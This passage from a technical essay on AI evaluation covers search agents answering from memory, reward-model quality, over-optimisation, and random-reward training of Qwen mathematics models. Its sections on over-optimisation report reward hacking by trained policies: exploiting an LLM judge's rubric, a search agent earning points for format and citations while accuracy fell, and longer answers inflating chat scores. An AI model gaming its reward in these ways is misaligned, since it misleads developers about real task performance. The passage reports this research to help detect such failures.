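*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines the same problem in agents that search the web. The existing test, BrowseComp, consists of obscure questions that should take a long search to answer. The researchers removed the search tools and gave each model four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 per cent of the questions correctly in at least one attempt. With search, it gained another 28.5 points.

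The researchers then let the agents search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answers, leaving misleading and irrelevant documents. The average score across six models fell from 26.1 per cent without tools to 6.2 per cent, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 per cent. If the agents had been answering only from memory, their scores should have stayed about the same.

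A missing artifact and a bad one had very different effects. The models could still answer from memory without the tools, but the misleading documents seem to have led them away from answers they knew. Removing an artifact and rerunning the task can therefore overestimate how well a system would compensate for a wrong one.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the drop as evidence that agents search mainly to confirm their own guesses. The agents' behavior gives this some support. More than half of their queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When an agent found a document that supported the answer, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. But the agents can't have ignored the documents altogether, because the misleading ones did harm.

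Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also found in *Task Matters* that stored knowledge and supplied text interfere with each other. They first identified each model's own answer to a question, then gave it a passage that agreed or disagreed with that answer. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its own answer in an implausible way. When they told it to ignore the passage and use its stored knowledge, accuracy fell from 89.2 per cent with an agreeing passage to 33.7 per cent with a plausible contradictory one.

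An instruction to use only the supplied facts, like the one in FEB-30, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do so. Invented facts are a better safeguard, because the model has no knowledge of its own to substitute. Sun and colleagues also found that a model's beliefs can bias how it grades other models' answers, which is a concern for any benchmark that relies on model judges.

The second half of *LiveBrowseComp* presents 335 new questions that models are unlikely to answer from memory. Each depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. Without tools, every model scored below 2 per cent. With search, they scored between 28.0 and 43.2 per cent, 14 to 36 points lower than their BrowseComp scores. People solved 31 per cent of the new questions and 30 per cent of the old ones, so the new questions do not seem to be harder in general.

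The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 scored 68.0 per cent on BrowseComp and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 51.4, but on the new questions DeepSeek led by 37.6 to 33.9. A developer choosing a search agent by its BrowseComp score could have picked the one that knew more instead of the one that searched better. Questions like these need to be replaced regularly because later models may learn the answers in training.

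### Tasks that need the document

A more lasting solution is to make the answer depend on information that exists only in the document. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) made 15 professional tasks of this kind, such as working out the cost of a product from its parts. Each came with a short document of private rules. In the product task, the overhead rate was 12 per cent and compounded at each level of assembly, and a part with no listed price counted as free. Without the document, a capable agent could make reasonable assumptions about these rules but could not work out which ones the task required.

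An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with the document and five times without it, with the same instructions each time. It succeeded in 51 of 75 attempts with the document (68%) and in none of the 75 without it. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, 75 failures would put the true success rate without the document below about 4%. One success would then multiply the odds that the agent had the document by at least 17.

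That comparison doesn't show what happens when a document is present but wrong. For the product task, Tian and colleagues wrote a version with three plausible but incorrect rules, including an overhead rate of 15 per cent. The agent failed all five attempts with this version, as it had without any document, and succeeded in all five with the correct one. The document's content clearly mattered here, unlike in Fu and colleagues' experiments. But this was a single task, and five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43 per cent.

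Making the document necessary prevents most false passes, but not false fails. Opus failed three of the tasks in every attempt even with the document. A second agent, running on Qwen3.6-Plus, succeeded in only 17 of 75 attempts with the document, and never on the product task or one about legal contracts. Tian and colleagues then put the rules and data for these two tasks directly into a conversation with Qwen, so it didn't need to find files or use tools (the contract task used a smaller set of contracts). Qwen stated the rules correctly and reached the right answer in all 20 conversations. The document was fine and Qwen could apply it, so the earlier failures probably came from handling files and tools or from the output format.

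Success on a task is also evidence only for the parts of the document that the task uses. In a task about indexing publications, Tian and colleagues cut the document from 4,379 bytes to 1,078, keeping the rules but removing the explanations and worked examples. Opus still succeeded every time, so its success with the full document was not evidence that the examples were right.

Tian and colleagues invented the rules in these tasks and built the grading around them, so the rules were correct by definition. A company that wants to test its real pricing rules this way needs correct prices from another source, just as the test of the simulated aircraft needed independent expected values.

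## Does a better trained model show that its reward model was good?

Since an essay has no correct score to learn from, developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*y*₂) − *r*(*y*₁)))

Training sets the scores *r* to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If one answer scores a point more than another, people should prefer it 73 per cent of the time. Raising both scores by ten would not change that percentage, so we can infer only the differences between scores from the choices.

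### Choosing answers and training on them

There are two main ways to use a reward model. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes *N* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, and only the order of the scores matters. The result still depends on what the policy writes. If its answers are all correct or all wrong, the quality of the reward model has no effect on whether the returned answer is correct.

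In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy. The training algorithm usually tries to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers *y* to the training prompts *x*. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

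The trained model's performance depends on the starting policy, the prompts, the algorithm, its settings and the length of training, as well as the reward model. The gaps between the reward model's scores also matter, because they determine how strongly training favours one answer over another. Training can help even when the scores contain no information about the quality of the answers, as when some language models got better at mathematics with random rewards.

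### Different rewards can produce the same behaviour

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons not to judge a reward by the behaviour of a policy trained on it. Training can fail because of the optimiser even when the reward is right (a false fail), and the policy can behave well even when the reward is wrong (a false pass).

In their example of a false pass, an agent can reach the states A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward also puts A first, but it ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the user's least favourite. Two of the six possible rankings put A first, and the agent's original behaviour is the same under both.

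Not every difference between two rewards is an error, however. Suppose a delivery robot can travel from a depot to a customer over a bridge or through a tunnel, and each step has a negative reward for the time it takes. We can choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each place, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

*R*′(*s*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

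This is called potential-based shaping. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the discount factor γ be 1, and let Φ be −5 at the bridge, 5 at the tunnel and 0 at the depot and the customer.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | −1 | −6 |
| Bridge to customer | −1 | 4 |
| Depot to tunnel | −3 | 2 |
| Tunnel to customer | −1 | −6 |

The first step towards the bridge now looks much worse than the first step towards the tunnel. But the bridge is still the best route. The totals are still −2 for the bridge and −4 for the tunnel, because shaping subtracts when you leave a place whatever it added when you arrived.

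*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping never changes which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't either, but any other change could make a different policy best in some environment. You therefore can't tell from a perfectly trained policy which of these equivalent rewards produced it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that when a reward is learned from people's demonstrations or choices, several rewards often fit the data equally well, even if the data are unlimited.

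Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing two rewards directly, without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC, removes the effect of shaping and then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of possible steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. They proved that a small distance limits the reward lost by training on one reward instead of the other, even in a new environment, if the chosen steps cover what the trained policies do there.

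*STARC* (2023) later criticised this guarantee because it doesn't limit the loss relative to the total reward available. EPIC is also hard to use in practice because it needs a true reward for comparison, which developers rarely have outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models built with different methods or data, reasoning that a large group of similar models is more likely to be right. Such agreement would be less reassuring if all the methods had the same bias.

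### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that this leaves out something that reinforcement learning needs. They define reward variance for a prompt as

E[(*r*(*y*) − E[*r*(*y*)])²]

where the averages are over the answers that the policy actually gives. It is high when the policy's likely answers receive clearly different scores.

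Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three answers, whose true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 has perfect accuracy, but its reward variance is 2,500 times smaller than that of the true rewards. The algorithm has little reason to favour one answer over another, so it changes the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

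(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

All else being equal, dividing the variance by 2,500 therefore raises this lower limit by a factor of about 14.

Multiplying the scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. But a reward model can still have low variance if it uses most of its scale on answers that the policy rarely gives.

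An inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than an accurate one. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, and the reward model gives one excellent answer a much higher score than the others, which it gives similar scores but ranks in the wrong order. It is right about only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2 per cent. If the starting policy sometimes gives the excellent answer, training will quickly make that answer more likely, and the other rankings will hardly matter. If the policy almost never gives it, training makes little progress because all the likely answers have similar scores. The best reward model can therefore depend on the policy. But in best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

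To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with six other reward models. They trained five of these on different mixtures of data. For the sixth, they moved the true scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but it improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first few passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the imperfect ones stopped helping sooner than the true reward and could begin to make the language model worse.

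After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the researchers built one of the six models to be accurate and train slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In another experiment, they trained several language models with four public reward models, and the most effective reward model depended on the language model.

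### When errors in the reward help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that a wrong score can sometimes speed up training. They analysed a simplified policy in which each answer has a number, called a logit, that determines its probability. The logit of answer *y* changes at the rate

π(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *V*)

where π(*y*) is the answer's current probability and *V* is the policy's average reward. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above average, but the speed also depends on how likely it already is.

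Suppose the policy gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 20 per cent of the time and bad ones (−1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.62. The excellent answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, so it seldom tries the excellent one. If the mediocre answer's reward is wrongly set to −1, its logit falls instead, and the policy moves directly towards the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

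Other errors make almost no difference, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy hardly ever gives. A wrong score also has little effect if it is below the policy's average score, because training will usually make that answer less likely anyway.

This matters when developers decide whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier at first, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. A developer who compared the final models could conclude that the more successful reward described the task better, when it was only easier to learn from.

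### What a reward model's test score predicts

If trained policies depend on so much besides the reward model, its score on a separate test may not predict how good those policies will be. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

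They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N selection. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, and each reward model selected the answers it scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they selected was 0.87. A high correlation is easier to obtain when models vary as widely in quality as these did, but the benchmark clearly predicted how well they would select answers.

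They then trained the same language model by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. Poor reward models tended to give worse results, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 the model reached when trained directly on the reward models' preference data. It was therefore impossible to tell from a good trained model where in that range its reward model fell.

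The similarity may also be partly due to how Malik and colleagues reported the results. For each reward model, they tried various settings and reported the score of the best version saved during training. This gives every reward model a fair chance, but it hides any harm from training past that point.

In other cases, the trained model did much worse even though the reward model had a high benchmark score. The largest drops came when developers had built the reward model from a different model than the policy. For example, some reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which descends from the same original Llama model but had different later training. Results also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. The same reward models could still be good at best-of-N selection, so a disappointing trained model was weak evidence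 that its reward model was inaccurate. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training method to their own base model instead of using the reward model itself.

Even for best-of-N selection, a strong correlation isn't guaranteed. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models could recognise what a particular user wants. They report that scores on their benchmark strongly predict later results, but the rank correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Both were calculated from only six reward models, and two unrelated rankings of six items would reach a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend the result by noting that they measured each model's accuracy on about a thousand examples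 per topic, but this doesn't make up for having so few models to rank.

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the prediction by changing how they measured accuracy. Their measure ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average, since such errors are unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative.

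### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write an explanation before they choose between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model comparing a comforting reply and a clinical reply to a user who froze during a presentation. The model correctly prefers the comforting reply, but its explanation is that the reply's bulleted list is easier to read. A policy trained on such choices might learn to write more lists rather than more considerate replies.

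Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. RRM-32B scored 74.7 per cent and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1. They used each to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy's scores on other tests collapsed with RRM-32B and improved with Qwen3-14B. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its explanation failed to match a reference explanation 59 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

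They then correlated two measures of their reward models with the trained policies' average score. Label accuracy, which counts correct choices, had a correlation of 0.366. A stricter measure, which counts a correct choice only if the explanation also matches the reference, had a correlation of 0.947. Lai and colleagues don't state how many reward models this covers, but they appear to have used seven: RRM-32B and six others whose results they list in full.

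Much of the difference comes from one failed training run, the one with RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures for the other six models give correlations of about 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Six models are too few for that remaining gap to be strong evidence. It is more convincing that the stricter measure distinguished RRM-32B from Qwen3-14B, while label accuracy did not.

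The explanations also need an independent standard. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the others matched them, and it scored highest of all the models on the stricter measure. Lai and colleagues checked its judgments against those of human annotators, but it may still favour its own way of explaining a choice. A system can also learn to imitate good explanations. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a changed prompt raised the agreement between a system's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because the system copied their wording, but it was no more precise at finding defects.

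The table compares the correlations from these experiments. Those of Ma and Shang and their colleagues are rank correlations.

| Experiment | Reward models | Predictor | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Benchmark score | Trained policy | 0.37 |
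| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Trained policy | −0.28 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reward variance | Trained policy | 0.83 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 for each of 4 policies | Accuracy, several versions | Trained policy | Below 0.4 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Label accuracy | Trained policy | 0.37 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Accuracy with a matching explanation | Trained policy | 0.95 |

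### How more training can reverse the result

A reward model that improves a policy at first can make it worse if training continues, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the true reward, as scored by the fixed model, first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell.

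Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern in a common newer method, in which a language model scores each answer against a list of criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to other medical questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5 to about 46 per cent.

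The reward would have looked good to somebody who stopped at step 240, but might have looked bad by step 600. The stronger judge can make mistakes too, but if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have risen along with the other score. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them. On science questions, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best.

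*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar failure in a search agent. The agent's reward included points for searching, citing sources and following a format, which it could earn without finding the right answer. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

The reward fails later because training changes the answers it has to score. A reward model may agree closely with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour and disagree completely about behaviour that policy rarely shows. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much improvement such a reward can guarantee. Let *c* be the correlation between the two rewards under the starting policy, and let *G* be the trained policy's gain according to the imperfect reward. The gain in true reward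 is at least

*cG* − √(1 − *c*²) × √(χ² − *G*²)

Here χ² measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's, and both gains are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9 and a measured gain of 2, the true gain is at least 0.73 if χ² is 10. If χ² is 30, the lower bound falls to −0.42, so the policy may have become worse despite the same measured gain. The formula doesn't apply if the trained policy does things the starting policy never did.

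More data on people's preferences can make heavier training safer, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence from the starting policy, *M* is the number of comparisons in the data, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 1,000 relevant comparisons (*pM* = 1,000), the limit rises until *K* reaches 7.6, then stays at 3.9σ. A million relevant comparisons raise that maximum to only 5.4σ. Training past the point where the limit stops rising risks over-optimisation.

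The derivation assumes that the quality of one answer is independent of the quality of another, which isn't true of real answers. However, the predicted pattern closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model again replaced human judges.

Best-of-N selection with 16 answers is a mild form of optimisation as measured by KL divergence. It can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the divergence can't exceed log 16, or about 2.8. A reward model that does well in this test has not had to score the unusual answers that long training can produce.

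An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a decline. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount will still always select the same answer as the true reward. Errors matter if they favour answers that optimisation can find. A policy that keeps improving under heavy training is therefore better evidence for its reward model than one that improved a little, at least for the kinds of answer it learned to give.

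Even then, the test of the final policy must be able to detect the harm. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and found that training with a 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise scores on ArenaHard, a chat test, mainly by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths were much more stable, and the policy did best when the scoring corrected for style.

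*CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained with rewards that a model assigned from images of their work. The share of successful attempts rose during training, but so did failures in which the robot misinterpreted the task. Other researchers had found that one such reward model, RoboReward, gave credit when a robot handled the wrong object. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen steady improvement and had no reason to suspect the reward.

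## Why did random rewards raise mathematics scores?

In training a language model on mathematics problems, a short program can replace the reward model. The program compares the language model's final answer with the known correct answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The rewards are still an intermediate artifact, because only the training algorithm uses them.

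Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when these rewards are wrong or meaningless in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and scored it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4 per cent before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
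| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were ones the model had given most often, so many were close to correct, and rewarding them may have taught it something. The coin toss could not have done so, because it did not depend on what the model had written, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The order of the last two rows depended on when training stopped. After 150 steps, the format reward had raised the score to 71.4 per cent and the coin toss to 65.0, but by step 300 the coin toss was ahead.

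The same rewards did little to help other models. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only when rewards were based on correct answers, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards.

Whatever caused the gains, a rise of 20 points on this model and this benchmark was almost no evidence that a reward carried information, because a reward with no information could produce the same rise. In the odds rule, the compensation rate was close to 1. This mattered for two recently published training methods, one that rewards the majority answer and one that uses a single problem. When Shao and colleagues reran them, both helped Qwen models but often did nothing for other models.

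AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems, separated the rewards better. It appeared after the training data of all these models had been collected. On these problems, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the rewards that did not use the full set of correct answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On the 2024 problems, coin-toss rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3.

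### A habit of writing code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. Averaged over the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58.3 per cent of its improvement.

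Shao and colleagues then encouraged the habit directly by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. When they withheld rewards from answers that contained code, the format reward stopped helping Qwen, but the wrong-answer reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500, so code can't be the only habit involved. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also suggests this, as it found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, where it almost never wrote code.

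### How clipping could strengthen a habit

It is tempting to think that random rewards worked because most of the rewarded answers happened to be right. But the training algorithm, GRPO, rules this out. It has the model answer each problem 16 times and converts each reward *r* into an advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If rewards are assigned by coin toss and most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too, so the two effects cancel out on average.

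The cancellation is not exact, because GRPO limits how far each update can go, a rule called clipping. The algorithm makes several updates with the same batch of answers. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. For each token, GRPO tries to increase

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Inside the range, rewards and penalties still cancel out. Once the ratio passes 1.2, a reward has no further effect, but a penalty still pushes the probability down. Below 0.8, only rewards have an effect, and they push it up.

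This restrains rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above any possible probability, so clipping never limits its increase. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model therefore concentrates on what it already tended to write, which helps only if that leads to right answers.

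When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores, though some runs still improved by chance. Two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could itself explain a smaller gain. They left the exact mechanism to future work in their 2025 paper, but presented clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

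Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. They also calculated that the correction from clipping was at most about a seventeenth the size of the unclipped update. This calculation doesn't settle the question, because the unclipped update averages zero under random rewards, whereas a small correction in a constant direction adds up over many steps. Their training runs are better evidence, and they show that a model can improve without clipping.

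### Had the model seen the problems before?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's original training data included the MATH-500 problems, which is known as contamination. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent, without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

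This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of the benchmark, but not that random rewards worked by bringing those memories out. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen on 700 problems with five steps of calculation and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. Because the answers were long decimals that the model could seldom match exactly, the correct reward gave partial credit for being close:

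1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the right one (the original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined Qwen's performance.

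Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came mainly from contamination rather than from Qwen's mathematical strength. But Qwen was much less sure of its answers to the new ten-step arithmetic problems than to MATH-500, so an explanation based on the model's strength would also predict little gain on them. Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to contamination combined with clipping, which favours answers that are already probable, as memorised answers are.

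They also found that part of the gain came from a low starting score. Qwen's base models did much worse when questions were in the official chat format, and much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to what it could already do without that format. Shao and colleagues also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise the untrained model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one when the untrained one is given a few worked examples, which are easy to add.

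### Tracing memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They counted a problem as leaked if Qwen got it wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and their measurements suggested that retrieval of a stored answer begins in layers 18 to 20. When they restored part of these layers to its state before this training, accuracy fell from 98 to 86 per cent on leaked MATH-500 problems but stayed at 70 per cent on LiveMathBench.

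The definition of a leaked problem assumes part of what the experiment was meant to show, because a model could also get a problem right for the first time by reasoning better or following the format. It is also unclear why the original model scored 78 per cent on problems supposedly chosen because it had got them wrong. The selection and the later test must have differed in some way.

A second experiment gives a more cautious estimate. Yan and colleagues built a detector for signs of memorisation and weakened the relevant part of the network only when the detector responded. The model then failed 19 (15 per cent) of the 128 MATH-500 problems it had newly solved. The detector did not respond to any of the 130 problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. At least some of the gain therefore seems to have depended on memory. The model still solved the other 109 MATH-500 problems, but not necessarily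 by reasoning, since the researchers think the memories are partly spread over other layers.

### Does a stronger model gain more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose *c* of its 16 answers are correct. With accurate rewards, those answers would together receive *c*(16 − *c*)/16 more than the average reward. Random rewards reduce this total by the same amount on average. The average loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, and it varies less from batch to batch when 14 are correct.

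This helps explain why training was steadier for models that were already accurate. It doesn't explain why they improved, because the formula shows that, on average, random rewards remove the whole advantage of correct answers. The loss is also just as small for a model with two correct answers as for one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers, but this too is a smaller harm, not a benefit.

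Their experiments support the idea better than the formula does. A version of Llama trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen did, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harder competition problems, its score fluctuated without improving much. So the effect is not limited to Qwen, and contamination alone is not enough to produce it. Contamination may still be necessary, since they note that the Llama model's base and teacher both showed signs of it on MATH-500.

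In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo2 on synthetic problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gains they found. They compared two saved versions of the model, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on higher-quality and task-focused data. Both versions learned from exactly the same answers and random rewards, 16 times each. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The quality of the answers can't explain why the later version gained more from the same answers, so something about the model being trained must matter too.

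In another experiment, they replaced each question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they also removed the instruction, no run ever scored above 23 per cent. The model apparently needed a cue about the kind of task, but not a problem to solve.

Mao and colleagues therefore propose random-reward training as a way to detect abilities that a model has but seldom uses. Ordinary scores can miss these abilities. For example, two versions of OLMo2 that both scored 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with correct rewards. Early versions gained little from any reward, later ones gained from correct rewards, and those from the last stage of training could also gain from random ones. Many of the headline figures come from the best of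 several runs, which is a weakness because picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, even though the random rewards contained no information about them.

### Why the cause is still open

These explanations overlap, since reciting a memorised answer and writing code are both things a model already tends to do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and did not settle on a cause, because the experiments on it differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. The review also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

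They recommend that researchers compare any new reward with random and format rewards, test more than one model family, and include problems written after the models' training cutoffs. A single run with random rewards may not be enough. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with the earlier version's answers, one run raised the later version's score from 13.5 to 80 per cent. The published average implies that the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. A developer who had done only one of those runs would probably have concluded that random rewards didn't work on this model, and might then have credited a new reward with a gain that random rewards could also produce.

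## Does a correct answer vouch for the reasoning steps behind it?

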